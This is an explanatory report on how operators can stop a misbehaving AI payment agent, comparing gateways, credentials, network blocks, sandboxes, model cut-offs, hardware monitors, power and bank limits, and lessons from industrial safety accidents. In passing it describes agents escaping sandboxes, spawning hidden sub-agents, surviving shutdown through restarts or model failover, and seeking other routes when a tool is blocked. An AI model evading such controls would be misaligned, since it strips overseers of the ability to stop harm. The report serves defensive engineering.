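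This arrangement also changes what the company has to prove. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026), a draft paper, discusses the safety case, which is the documented argument that a system is safe enough to use. Run-time assurance is appealing because the safety case can be about the gate instead of the AI behind it, so a developer can retrain or replace the AI without repeating the argument. This would help the furniture maker, whose model supplier may release several new versions a year.

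The draft also warns that a widely used way of certifying such systems breaks the conditions for this separation. The separation is also easy to lose by accident. If the company sets its alarm by studying how the old model fails, its evidence about the alarm may not apply to the new model. A rule that refuses every unlisted account, whatever the agent asks for, doesn't have this weakness. The gate's safety case also doesn't show that the agent does its job well, because a perfect gate would prevent harm even from an agent that submitted only bad payments.

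Copying the structure of Simplex doesn't reproduce its guarantees. Engineers can often define mathematically which states an aircraft can recover from, but nobody has a similar definition of a reasonable payment. *ADMITBench* (2026), a test of AI advice for industrial plants, uses a separate evaluator to judge the AI's proposals and explicitly disclaims the formal guarantees of run-time assurance. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a gate for agents' changes to cloud computing systems. The gate can ensure that every change goes through the approval procedure, but the judgement that a change is sensible remains probabilistic.

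### Detecting, deciding and stopping in time

A car's stopping distance includes the distance it covers before the driver reacts, and a payment agent also keeps working while people decide what to do. A stop prevents irreversible harm only if:

time to detect + time to decide + time to execute < time until irreversible harm

Suppose a fault makes the agent pay the same £500 invoice twice a second. An alarm sounds after 20 seconds, a clerk takes 60 seconds to decide, and cancelling the credential takes another 5. In those 85 seconds, 170 payments go out, worth £85,000. If the gate automatically limits the agent to ten payments a minute, evenly spaced, only about 14 go out in the same time, worth £7,000. The cap works without anyone noticing the fault.

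The exact form of the cap matters. A gate that allows ten payments per clock minute, without spacing them, could release ten at the end of one minute, ten during the next and ten at the start of the third, so all 30 could leave within 85 seconds.

The company has to plan for a slow response as well as a typical one. If the clerk needs the finance director's permission and takes half an hour to get it, the uncapped agent could make 3,650 payments, while the capped agent would make about 304. Letting the clerk stop the agent without asking would help more than a faster alarm.

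These figures also determine how early a Simplex-style switch must happen. Suppose the company must always keep £60,000 for wages, and a low bank balance triggers the alarm. If £85,000 can leave during the response, the alarm must be set at £145,000. With the cap, £67,000 is enough. A company with £100,000 in the bank could therefore safely run the capped agent but not the uncapped one.

The other way to satisfy the condition is to delay the harm. If the bank holds every payment for ten minutes, the clerk can still cancel all 170 after 85 seconds, as long as the cancellation covers payments already in the queue. The hold delays legitimate payments too, so the company might use it only for new payees or large amounts.

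A reference monitor avoids the race for any violation that its rules cover, because the payment waits until the check is complete. If the monitor lets something harmful through, somebody has to notice it afterwards, which may take far longer than 20 seconds. A faster off switch wouldn't help against an attacker who takes £50 a week through ordinary-looking invoices, because the theft could continue for months before anyone noticed.

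### What a safe state requires

A stop must leave the system in a safe state, a condition in which it can remain without causing further harm. Switching off a flying aircraft's controllers doesn't achieve this, which is why Simplex needs a second controller. Stopping a payment agent may leave a task half finished, although it seems easier than stopping an aircraft's controllers because unsent money stays in the account.

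Suppose the clerk cancels the credential just after the bank has accepted a payment to the timber merchant but before the agent has recorded it. If the clerk then pays the invoice by hand, the merchant gets the money twice. As a precaution, *Agenra* counts an authorised attempt against the agent's quota even if nobody knows whether it succeeded. But it doesn't undo anything, so somebody still has to ask the bank whether the payment went through.

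Refusing a single action can cause similar confusion. If the gate holds a payment and later refuses it, the agent may already have told the timber merchant that the money is on its way. *Kairos* therefore requires the monitor to tell the agent about the refusal, so that the agent doesn't continue as if the payment had gone through.

Payments the agent scheduled last week may also remain scheduled at the bank after its credential is removed. A safe state for the furniture maker therefore means that no new payments start, somebody has reviewed the scheduled ones, and the records show which payments are complete, cancelled or uncertain. The safe state also needs an end date, because the company can stop payments for a day without much harm, but after a month it will have unpaid workers and no timber.

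A fallback that once worked may stop working as the system changes. Wang, Hovakimyan and Sha note in *RSimplex* that a physical failure can change how a machine behaves, so that a Simplex design made for the undamaged machine no longer works. Similarly, a plan for two clerks to take over from an agent by hand may work at 50 invoices a week but fail once the agent has let the company grow to 2,000 a week.

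### The requirements, and what can be proved

Mathematical proof can support parts of a stopping system, but always under assumptions. Goujon (2026) states these unusually explicitly in *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems*, a proposed design that has not been peer reviewed. The design's main guarantee is that every action passing an enforcement point carries a verified authorisation. This assumes that every path has a correct enforcement point, that the cryptographic keys are intact, and that the action executed is identical to the one checked. The last assumption would fail if the agent could change the account number after the enforcement point had approved a payment. Goujon treats the design's speed targets as goals still to be tested.

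*Agenra* has proofs for the core functions of its monitor, written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check mathematical proofs about programs. Its guarantees still depend on the compiler that turns the code into a working program, the tool descriptions, and the protection of the route from approval to action. A proof can show that a gate follows its rules, but not that the rules are right or that a clerk will answer the alarm.

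For the furniture maker, the full list of requirements is:

| Requirement | What it means for the payment agent | What can be proved, and what rests on assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Complete coverage | The agent has no way to cause a payment without passing the gate | Provable for a described system; assumes the description includes every route |
| Protection from the agent | The agent can't change the gate's code, rules, data or credentials | Partly provable; assumes sound hardware, software and key storage |
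| Simplicity | Short, fixed rules decide, without a language model | Provable that the code follows the rules; assumes a correct compiler |
| An enforceable rule | The rule forbids a definite event that the gate can prevent, such as payment to an unlisted account | Provable that a monitor can enforce it; whether it captures what the company wants is a judgement |
| Independence | The gate doesn't share the agent's model or rely on data the agent controls | Shared parts are open to inspection; how often both fail together needs measurement |
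| Enough time | Detection, decision and execution finish before the money is beyond recovery | The arithmetic is certain; the times need measurement, and the human one varies most |
| A safe state | New payments stop, unfinished ones are on record, and urgent bills still get paid | Provable for some physical systems; for an office, it rests on planning and practice |
| Regular testing | Staff stop the agent on a schedule, time each step and try the fallback | Shows that the stop worked on that day; assumes nothing important has changed since |
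| Authority to act | The person on duty may stop all payments without asking permission | Not provable; rests on clear rules and on managers who don't punish a false alarm |

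## The intervention points available, from tool gateway to power supply

Somebody could stop the furniture maker's payment agent at eight points, ranging from the gateway that passes on its requests to the power supply of the computer it runs on. One of them, the bank, is outside the company. None meets every requirement for a guaranteed stop, so the company needs to know what each one leaves running. Government advice and manufacturers' documents describe many of these points. These sources are good evidence of what engineers can build, but weak evidence of how well it works during an attack.

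### What government agencies advise

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took unauthorised actions. Ollie Whitehouse, its chief technology officer, warned that detecting such incidents after the fact would not be enough. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that the NCSC told organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because agents or attackers may bypass them.

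The NCSC's guidance on agentic AI starts with how much autonomy an agent needs, since more autonomy means more damage when something goes wrong. According to Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, the NCSC also wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately. It warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also have to restrict the agent's network access and interrupt its communication with the model.

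The NCSC intends to replace this advice with formal guidance. It published further advice on 24 November, but that covers defending against other people's automated attack tools, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. The August advice therefore appears to be the NCSC's latest on controlling an organisation's own agents.

The joint guidance of 1 May 2026 from the Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies focuses more on preparing to stop an agent than on the moment of stopping. The agencies advise operators to set agents to stop and consult a person when they are uncertain, and to restrict an agent's permissions automatically when it behaves unexpectedly. They also want systems to keep part of their service running when some functions fail.

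The agencies refer readers to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, for advice on governing AI in the computers that control equipment such as pumps and turbines. Simply switching off the controller of such equipment may be dangerous, as it may be in an aircraft.

### The tool gateway

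A tool gateway is a server that receives an agent's requests and passes them to the tools that carry them out. The furniture maker's payment gate is a gateway with one tool behind it. A larger company might route payments, email, purchasing and databases through one gateway.

An employee can stop payments by setting the gateway to refuse them. The change applies from the next request and doesn't recall anything the gateway has already passed to the bank. This is the least disruptive stop, because the agent can keep reading invoices and answering suppliers while payments are off.

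The drawback of turning off a tool is that the agent may look for another way to finish its task. Help Net Security's *NVIDIA wants AI agent safety enforced in silicon* (2026) reports that the chip company NVIDIA warns agents can stray from their tasks when an action is blocked or a tool is missing. An agent that can no longer pay the timber merchant might email a clerk and ask for a manual transfer. Whoever turns off one tool should therefore watch the others or turn them off too.

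A gateway controls which tools the agent can start, but it may not control everything they do afterwards. If the agent asks a batch program to pay 300 invoices, the gateway passes on a single request, and refusing the next request does not stop the batch. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside the system's monitoring boundary. They recommend a list of approved tools and versions, which would prevent an update from giving a tool new capabilities unnoticed.

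### Identity and credentials

Cancelling a credential works wherever the agent is running. If the credential gave access to a bank, even a copy of the agent on a forgotten server loses that access. The agent's process continues, though, and can still do anything that doesn't require the credential, such as changing files on the computer it runs on.

Cancelling a credential cuts off every program that uses it. If the payment agent shares a key with the program that orders timber, cancelling the key also stops those orders, so the finance director may hesitate to do it. The NCSC and the six agencies both recommend a separate identity for each agent. The agencies also want a registry of approved agents, which operators regularly compare with the agents that are running. Services should refuse any agent or key that isn't in the registry, so operators could stop an agent by removing its entry.

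Cancelling a token may not stop an agent immediately, because some services check a token's signature and expiry date but not whether the issuer has cancelled it. Suppose the bank works this way and the faulty agent is repeating its £500 payment at the capped rate of ten a minute. If the token has an hour left when the clerk cancels it, up to 600 more payments could go out, worth £300,000. With five minutes left, up to 50 could go out, worth £25,000. Both sets of advice favour short-lived credentials.

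The agencies describe a similar weakness in a customer support system that checks an agent's permissions only at startup and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who takes over a scheduling component can keep using account-management functions because the system does not recheck the permission. In such a system, withdrawing a permission has no effect until something forces a new check. The remedy is to check the permission at every request.

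The NCSC suggests another arrangement, a proxy that adds the credential to a request after it has left the agent. The agent never receives the bank token, so it can't copy the token or pass it to another agent. A clerk can also turn off the proxy to stop payments immediately, even if the bank would accept the token for another hour. But unless something also checks the payee, the proxy will attach a valid credential to a payment to an attacker. An attacker who took over the proxy would have every credential it holds.

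### The outbound network

The NCSC advises organisations to block an agent's network connections by default and permit only the ones it needs. Where a list of permitted destinations is too crude, a proxy that can interpret a service's traffic can hold unusual communications until a person approves them.

The NCSC also sets out a four-level scale for network restrictions, ranging from unrestricted access to no external access and a locally hosted model. A payment agent seems unable to reach the highest level because it has to contact the bank, but the furniture maker could come close by delivering invoices to an internal folder and letting only the payment gate connect to the outside. The company would also have to run its own model, which might be less capable.

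In an emergency, the network administrator or cloud company can block all traffic to and from the agent's computer. This takes seconds if someone has already written the firewall rule. Some firewalls apply a new rule only to new connections, so the administrator may have to close existing ones separately. Once all traffic is blocked, the agent can still alter any files it can access, and banks will still process payments they have already accepted.

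A broad block can also interfere with the response. If it covers the whole office, the clerk can't open the bank's website to cancel payments. Putting the agent on its own section of the network avoids this, as long as the administrator leaves a route for logs and for the people managing the shutdown.

Outsiders may notice trouble before the operator does. The NCSC therefore encourages organisations to make their agents' traffic easy to trace, for example by using internet addresses that others can look up. A supplier whose website receives thousands of requests from the furniture maker's agent would then know which company to call.

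### The sandbox and the host

The host is the physical or virtual machine on which the harness runs. Its administrator can end the agent's process, pause the machine or delete it. Pausing a virtual machine is often the best choice, because it stops everything running on it and keeps the contents of memory for investigators. Deleting it may destroy that evidence, and ending one process may miss others that the agent started.

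The stop may also be brief. Many servers run a supervisor program that restarts software after a crash. Unless the administrator disables or reconfigures it, the supervisor may treat the deliberate stop as a crash and restart the agent within seconds.

Shutting down an agent's computer also stops any other work running on it. The NCSC has a second scale for how isolated an agent is, ranging from one that runs beside other work without isolation to one on dedicated hardware. If the furniture maker's agent shares a server with payroll and the online shop, shutting down the server stops all three, whereas shutting down a dedicated machine stops only the agent's work.

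A sandbox can limit damage before anyone has to shut down the host. NVIDIA's open-source software OpenShell runs agents in isolated environments and controls their access to files, networks and processes. According to Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue*, NVIDIA designed it to permit nothing at first and grant access only under defined policies. OpenShell enforces these restrictions outside the agent.

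The NCSC warns that agents may find and exploit configuration mistakes or vulnerabilities in these controls. If an agent gets out of the sandbox this way, pausing the sandbox stops only what is still inside it. The NCSC recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks of their configuration. For especially risky work, it considers the most robust option to be a disconnected environment with all tools and information downloaded in advance.

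### The model service

An agent that loses contact with its model can't make new decisions, but the harness can still carry out requests it has already received. Programs that the agent wrote earlier can also keep running, because they don't need the model. If the agent scheduled a script to pay rent every Monday, the script will still run next Monday.

The model company can stop serving the agent's account, and the operator can block the agent's connection to the model. The NCSC's advice on interrupting communication with the model gives operators a reason to prepare this block. Either method takes effect by the next request, although a response already in progress may still arrive.

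At the highest level of the NCSC's network scale, the model runs locally and no outside model company is involved in the agent's daily work, so only the operator can disconnect the model. The furniture maker would be better protected against data leaks but would lose an outside party that could stop the agent if the furniture maker's staff failed to.

The NCSC also recommends separating the agent's work, the supporting infrastructure and inference (running the model to produce responses) from one another. If the agent and model share a computer, a network block can't cut the connection between them, and an agent that escapes its sandbox may be able to reach the model server.

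Closing the company's whole model account would also disable its customer service chatbot, so the payment agent should have a separate account. Precautions against outages can defeat the shutdown. If the developer has set the harness to switch to another company's model when the first stops responding, closing the account will trigger that switch and the agent will keep running.

### Hardware monitoring and NVIDIA's Sentry

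A monitor on the agent's own computer may fail if the agent takes control of the operating system, so NVIDIA puts a monitor on a separate processor. *NVIDIA Open Agent Safety Platform* (NVIDIA, 2026) compares this with the way web browsers became safer by isolating each page instead of trusting its code. In the platform, OpenShell runs the agent on the main processor, and a monitor called Sentry runs on a BlueField-4, a processor that handles a server's network traffic.

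*Inside NVIDIA Sentry* (2026) describes a design that places the BlueField-4 on the server's only path to the AI model. A proxy there inspects traffic in both directions and enforces rules about what the agent may access. A second component, DOCA Argus, reads the server's memory from outside to check the environment in which the agent runs. NVIDIA claims that Sentry remains trustworthy even when the server isn't, and that it can contain an agent within milliseconds.

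In BlueField Astra, a related NVIDIA design, administrators program the network hardware through a separate port. NVIDIA similarly claims that customers' software can't tamper with these settings, even when that software has a whole physical machine to itself. If this is right, a cloud company could still disconnect a server after an agent had taken over the server's operating system.

Containment in milliseconds would be much faster than the 85 seconds the furniture maker's staff needed to stop the agent by hand. But the speed helps only with violations that Sentry recognises. Gulf News points out that Sentry enforces predetermined boundaries and isn't a universal off switch. If the operator permits payments to new accounts, a payment to an attacker's new account may not break any rule. Cutting the path to the model also doesn't cancel earlier payments that are still waiting at the bank.

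The memory monitor also has limits. NVIDIA describes it as reading only kernel structures, the records that the core of an operating system keeps about the programs it runs. These records can reveal an unexpected program, but they probably won't show that an invoice contains the wrong account number. According to NVIDIA's *Networking DOCA SDK Documentation* for an earlier version, operators can set a delay between scans and must repeat a setup step after kernel updates. The monitor might therefore miss a process that starts and finishes between scans, and it might not read memory correctly if an operator forgets the setup step.

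NVIDIA also advertises threat detection up to 1,000 times faster than software-only tools that need no program installed on the host. This comparison does not measure how many violations the system misses or how often it stops legitimate work. *NVIDIA überwacht NVIDIA*, an article on the German technology site Hardwareluxx, treats it as an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect and prevent every kind of unwanted activity. The answer will depend partly on the operator's rules and partly on how well the monitoring recognises bad behaviour, and an independent test would have to measure both.

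Hardwareluxx also notes that NVIDIA supplies both the hardware that runs the agent and the hardware that monitors it. The separate processor should protect against an agent that takes over the main one, but it offers less protection against a design flaw common to both products, or against an operator who copies the same mistaken rule into OpenShell and Sentry. Sentry can also use specialised AI models to look for changes in behaviour, and those models may share weaknesses with the agent's model.

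Help Net Security reports that Sentry needs supported hardware, while companies can adapt OpenShell to run on other makers' processors. To use Sentry, the furniture maker would probably have to rent computers from a company that had installed it, and would then need to know who wrote the rules and who could order a stop.

### The power supply

Cutting the power stops a computer even if every program on it has failed. For a single machine in the furniture maker's office, this may be as simple as switching it off at the wall. A backup battery may keep the machine running, so staff also need to know where the battery's switch is.

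If the company rents its computer from a cloud provider, only the provider can cut the power, and it will be reluctant to do so when the same equipment serves other customers. Cutting power to one machine may not stop the agent anyway, because cloud services often recover from hardware faults by restarting failed jobs on another machine.

A sudden power cut erases working memory and may leave records half written. Payments already sent to the bank still go ahead. When the power returns, the computer may restart the agent automatically. Cutting the power is therefore a last resort for when nobody can stop the computer in a more orderly way.

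### Limits in the receiving system

The bank can reject or hold a payment without knowing where the agent is running, or even that an agent sent the request. A hold at the bank is also the only one of these stops that can catch a payment the bank has accepted but not yet sent.

An automatic limit acts as the payment arrives. A hold placed by a person is only as quick as the bank's website or telephone line, and any hold is useless if nobody reviews the payment before the hold ends. A hold on the whole account may also stop wages and rent. To avoid this, the furniture maker could give the agent its own account with £20,000 in it, no overdraft and no automatic refill. The agent could then lose no more than £20,000 from that account, even if nobody noticed the fault.

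Other receiving systems can apply similar limits. The six agencies advise operators to quarantine any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it. If the system that stores the logs enforces this rule, an agent can't erase the record of what it did.

The NCSC's November advice adds measures for organisations under attack from other people's agents. They include limits on how many requests an account, token or session can make, and "honeytokens", which are decoys placed where no legitimate user would go. The furniture maker could adapt the decoy idea by creating a fictitious supplier that never sends invoices. Any attempt to pay it would be a strong sign that something was wrong.

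| Intervention point | Who can use it | How fast it acts | What keeps running | What else it may disrupt | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | Operator, or the gateway's host | From the next request | The agent, its other tools and jobs already started | Other users of the same tool | The agent finds another route |
| Credentials | Operator or issuer | At once, or when the token expires | The agent's local work | Programs that share the credential | A service relies on an old permission |
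| Outbound network | Operator or cloud company | Seconds, if the rule is ready | Local work and accepted payments | Logs, administration and office traffic | Open connections or permitted destinations remain |
| Sandbox and host | Operator or cloud company | Seconds | Work on other machines | Anything sharing the host | The agent escapes or restarts |
| Model service | Model company or operator | By the next request | Scripts and requests already issued | Other applications on the account | The harness switches to another model |
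| Hardware monitor | Operator or cloud company | Milliseconds, according to NVIDIA | Work already sent elsewhere | Legitimate work that matches a rule | The rules or the detection miss the violation |
| Power | Owner of the site or equipment | At once, unless there is a battery | Work on other machines and accepted payments | Everything on the machine | The job restarts elsewhere |
| Receiving system | Bank or other recipient | At once if automatic, slower by hand | The agent and its other activities | Legitimate payments | A harmful payment looks normal |

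### Shutting down the payment agent

Suppose the furniture maker's finance director discovers that the agent has been paying the wrong accounts. An employee ends the agent's process on the server, and the activity on the screen stops.

Forty payments, worth £60,000, are still waiting at the bank, which will send them at 3.00. The agent's bank token works until 3.30. A scheduled job starts a new copy of the agent every hour. Two sub-agents (agents the first one created to do parts of its work) are still running on a rented server. One is emailing suppliers and the other is preparing Monday's payments with a copy of the token. The six agencies warn that operators can't always see the sub-agents an agent creates.

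The company has 20 minutes before the money starts to leave. If the employee spends the first 30 searching for sub-agents, the search may succeed but the £60,000 will be gone. The shutdown should therefore begin with the harm that will soonest become irreversible:

1. **Hold the payments at the bank.** The hold must cover both the 40 payments in the queue and any new ones. If the company can place it only by telephone, somebody else should start on the credentials during the call.
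2. **Cancel the credentials.** The employee starts with any that can create new tokens, because otherwise the harness may replace the one that has just stopped working. The sub-agents' credentials have to go too. The six agencies recommend recording every delegation of authority and giving it an expiry time, which would make these credentials easier to find.
3. **Turn off scheduled jobs and automatic restarts.** This has to happen before 3.00, when the next copy of the agent is due to start. The employee should also look for jobs that the agent created itself.
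4. **Cut the network and the connection to the model.** The block has to cover the rented server as well as the main one, but leave a route for logs and administrators. Closing the agent's model account also stops new decisions by any undiscovered sub-agent that uses it.
5. **Pause the machines, save the evidence and end the processes.** By now the remaining processes can do much less damage, so the employee has time to copy their memory and logs. The sub-agents need stopping as well as the main agent.
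6. **Check for anything still active.** Staff compare the registry with the programs that are running, and watch the bank and model service for new requests. A rejected request from the agent's old token would show that a copy of it had survived somewhere.
7. **Restore the work by hand.** A clerk reviews the 40 payments, releases the genuine ones and cancels the rest. Somebody also checks the supplier records for altered account numbers before Monday's payments.

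The hold should remain until the clerk has finished the review. Before the company uses an agent again, it should issue new credentials and restore a version it knows worked properly. The six agencies recommend keeping earlier versions for this purpose. Restarting the agent unchanged could bring back the same fault and any planted instructions stored in its memory.

The order of interventions depends on what the agent is doing. If it is deleting the company's files, the employee should pause the server first, because a bank hold would not save them. If it is sending confidential documents to a stranger, the employee should cut its network access first. A written plan should therefore identify the first action for each kind of harm.

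The plan also needs people who can carry it out. In a small company, the finance director may control the bank account, while an outside contractor runs the network and the application's developer manages the scheduled jobs. The NCSC recommends naming the people responsible for an agent's activity, and suggests that organisations may want to run early experiments during office hours before letting agents work at night or over weekends. The furniture maker might reach all three people in time at 2.40 on a Friday afternoon, but early on a Sunday morning it would probably have to depend on the bank's automatic limits.

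## What other industries have learned from separate protection systems

The furniture maker's shutdown plan exists only on paper, but chemical plants, hospitals, nuclear power stations and stockbrokers have decades of experience with separate protection systems, including accidents in which the systems failed or nobody had installed them.

### Shutdown systems in process plants

In a refinery or chemical plant, a computer system continuously regulates levels, temperatures and pressures. Hazardous plants usually add a safety instrumented system, which shuts down all or part of the process when a measurement passes a fixed limit. This system has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, which are used only for this purpose.

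Engineers keep the control and shutdown systems separate because emergencies often start with a fault in the control system. If the gauge on a petrol tank sticks at half full, the control system keeps filling the tank, and a shutdown system that used the same gauge would let the pumping continue. Separation also matters because staff often adjust the control system, and an adjustment could disable a safety function that ran on the same computer.

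Engineers use layers of protection analysis, which the chemical industry developed in the 1990s, to decide how much protection a hazard needs. They take one cause and one consequence at a time, estimate how often the cause occurs, and multiply that frequency by the probability that each protective layer will fail on demand. They then compare the result with a target frequency.

A safeguard has to pass several tests before it counts as a layer. GE's *LOPA Workflow*, a software manual, lists four from IEC 61511, the international standard for safety systems in process plants: independence, specificity, dependability and auditability. For example, a tank's emergency valve is independent if it works whatever has happened to the tank's gauge and the other layers. It is specific if its purpose is to stop that tank from overflowing, dependable if it rarely fails, and auditable if somebody can test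 it and check the records.

HSL (2016), a presentation from the laboratory of Britain's Health and Safety Executive, requires each protection layer to be independent of the cause of the emergency as well as of the other layers. If a stuck gauge causes the emergency, an alarm that relies on that gauge does not count as protection, however reliable the alarm itself is.

Here is the calculation for the tank, with invented figures:

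| Step | Figure | Frequency so far |
|---|---|---|
| The gauge sticks while the tank is filling | 0.1 a year | Once in 10 years |
| A separate alarm sounds, but the operator doesn't stop the pump in time | 0.1 | Once in 100 years |
| The petrol ignites with somebody nearby | 0.1 | Once in 1,000 years |
| The safety instrumented system fails to close the valve | 0.01 | Once in 100,000 years |

Engineers often do the last step in reverse. If the company's target is once in 100,000 years and the first three rows give once in 1,000 years, the shutdown system may fail at most once in 100 demands. *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach* (Chambers, 2020) describes this use of the method and also covers hazards with several causes. For example, an operator might send a delivery to a tank that is already full. If that happened as often as the gauge stuck,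 and the same layers applied, the total would double and the shutdown system could fail at most once in 200 demands.

The answer depends heavily on whether the layers are independent. If the alarm used the stuck gauge, the fire would happen once in 10,000 years instead of once in 100,000. If the shutdown system used it too, the fire would happen once in 100 years, even though the plant would still nominally have two layers.

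A separate layer of protection doesn't help if it isn't working. In December 2005 a petrol tank overflowed at the Buncefield depot, north of London, and the vapour exploded. The tank's gauge had stuck, and a separate high-level switch that should have stopped the filling wasn't working. Following recommendations made after the accident, HSE's *A review of Layers of Protection Analysis (LOPA) analyses of overfill* examined how fuel storage companies carried out these analyses, to improve the guidance.

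The furniture maker could use the same tests to count its own layers. A filter and a monitor that run on one language model would count as one layer at most. A monitor with an unmeasured miss rate wouldn't count, and neither would an untested off switch. The company might find that only the fixed limits at its payment gate and its bank count.

### The Therac-25 and the machine before it

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine made by AECL. Leveson and Turner's *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993) counts six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987 in which the machine gave patients massive overdoses, killing some and seriously injuring others. Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), which draws on their research, explains that the machine relied on its computer alone for safety. It had no hardware interlocks, which physically prevent a machine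 from operating in a dangerous state.

An older model, the Therac-20, did have interlocks. Its software contained the same error that contributed to deaths in Tyler, Texas, but Leveson and Turner report that the interlocks reduced the consequences. Staff using a Therac-20 might have noticed only an interrupted treatment. The machine's good record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, and gave no reason to think the software would be safe alone. Leveson and Turner call it naive to assume that software is safe in a new system because it was used extensively in an old one.

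A company could easily make this mistake with an agent. If the furniture maker's agent runs for two years behind a payment gate without losing any money, a manager may conclude that the agent is reliable and the gate only causes delays. The gate's log is better evidence of the agent's reliability. If it shows that the gate refused 30 payments to wrong accounts in that time, the agent isn't reliable, and staff should have investigated each refusal as a near miss.

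The accidents also show the limits of repairing faults one at a time. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, the manufacturer modified the Therac-25 at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, in September 1985. Leveson and Turner report that a woman treated there that December developed striped red marks on her hip. Staff continued her treatment, and nobody acknowledged that the machine had malfunctioned until after later accidents. Leveson and Turner argue that complex software always has another bug, so fixing each one after an accident didn't make the machine safe. Retraining a model to resist the latest successful attack has a similar weakness. *The Therac-25 Incidents* argues that engineers should not accept software as a single point of failure, just as they would not accept hardware as one.

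Interlocks would not have solved every problem. Leveson and Turner criticise earlier accounts for blaming only a software error, when management and organisation also contributed. They also note that most computer-related accidents come from mistakes in the requirements, such as a situation nobody considered, and relatively few from coding errors. An interlock designed from the same requirements could have the same gap.

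Calling a protection system "hardware" also doesn't guarantee that it is separate. In *The Therac-25*, looking back after 30 years, Leveson observed that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A company that buys hardware protection for its agents should therefore find out which software controls when that protection acts.

### Five levels of defence and one flood

Nuclear engineers have developed defence in depth further than most. IAEA's *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), a report from an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels:

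| Level | Purpose | Main means |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation and failures | Cautious design, good construction and operation |
| 2 | Control abnormal operation and detect failures | Control, limiting and protection systems |
| 3 | Control the accidents that the designers planned for | Safety systems and accident procedures |
| 4 | Control severe accidents and limit their consequences | Extra equipment and accident management |
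| 5 | Reduce the harm from a large release of radioactive material | Emergency response outside the plant |

These levels are still in use, and the IAEA's *Assessment of Defence in Depth for Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) assesses plants against them. The 1996 report calls the independence of the levels a key element. It also warns that a fire, flood or earthquake could both cause an accident and disable the means of dealing with it.

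On 11 March 2011, a magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck off the coast of Japan. At the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant, sensors detected the shaking and the three operating reactors shut down automatically. The earthquake cut off the plant's outside electricity, and emergency diesel generators started as intended. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a shutdown, so the reactors still needed cooling to reach a safe state.

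The first tsunami wave arrived about 40 minutes after the earthquake, and the seawalls, designed for a tsunami of 5.5 metres, held it back. About ten minutes later a second wave, which ran up to 14 or 15 metres, flooded the site. According to the IAEA's *The Fukushima Daiichi Accident*, the water caused common-cause failures at each of the first three levels. The fourth level wasn't available either, because the operators had lost electrical power, essential instruments and most of their controls, and their procedures didn't cover the situation. The fuel melted in three reactors. The only remaining protection was the emergency response outside the plant, including the evacuation of everyone within 20 kilometres.

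If a flood that disables all of these levels comes once in 1,000 years, a severe accident can be expected at least that often, however reliable each level is otherwise.

The shared weakness at Fukushima was the site's low height above the sea. The natural ground stood 30 to 35 metres above the local reference level, and TEPCO, the plant's owner, cut it to 10 metres for the first four reactors. IAEA investigators attribute this mainly to the cost of supplying cooling water, together with historical records that suggested little danger from floods. Before 2011, TEPCO's trial calculations gave flood levels similar to those the tsunami later reached, but the company was still evaluating them when the tsunami came and had added no protection. Japanese regulations didn't require a full reassessment of the site's hazards.

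The IAEA concluded that defence in depth remained valid but that plants needed more independence, more diversity and better protection against such hazards. *Implementation of Defence in Depth at Nuclear Power Plants*, from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency, also found the concept valid. Both agencies had long supported it, but the accident fits their reading, because the levels failed when water reached them all.

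A cheap and convenient service that every layer uses, such as one cloud account or one administrator login, may be the equivalent of low ground for AI systems. If the furniture maker keeps its agent, payment gate, logs and off switch in the same account, an attacker who takes over that account can disable them all. Staff might also lose the ability to see what was happening, as the operators did at Fukushima.

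Another rule in the 1996 report is that having several levels of defence doesn't justify running a plant when one of them is missing. This rule would suit agents too. If the furniture maker's monitor breaks down, the company should hold payments until the monitor is fixed rather than rely on the remaining layers.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Trading software resembles a payment agent more closely than a reactor does, because it acts within fractions of a second and other people's systems carry out its orders. On 1 August 2012 a faulty program at Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, sent millions of unintended orders to the market in 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million.

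The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes the causes in detail. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying most of the findings. It had written new code for its order router, a program that split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the market. A technician failed to copy the code to one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

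The eighth server still held an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function had once counted the shares traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter elsewhere in 2005 and never retested the function. On the morning of 1 August, a setting that Knight had reused for its new code activated the old function on that server. The server processed 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them after they were complete. Another part of Knight's system had recorded the customer orders as filled, but that information didn't reach the router.

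Knight had several chances to catch the fault. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error, but the emails weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. Knight also checked incoming orders before they reached the router, but it didn't adequately check the orders the router sent out.

The unwanted shares accumulated in an account with a $2 million limit, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, which didn't display the limits or raise an alarm and fell behind when trading was heavy. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion, counting both shares it had bought and shares it had sold without owning. These grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, so an automatic stop at $2 million would have acted almost immediately.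 It might also have interrupted legitimate trading at other times, because the account held positions from several sources.

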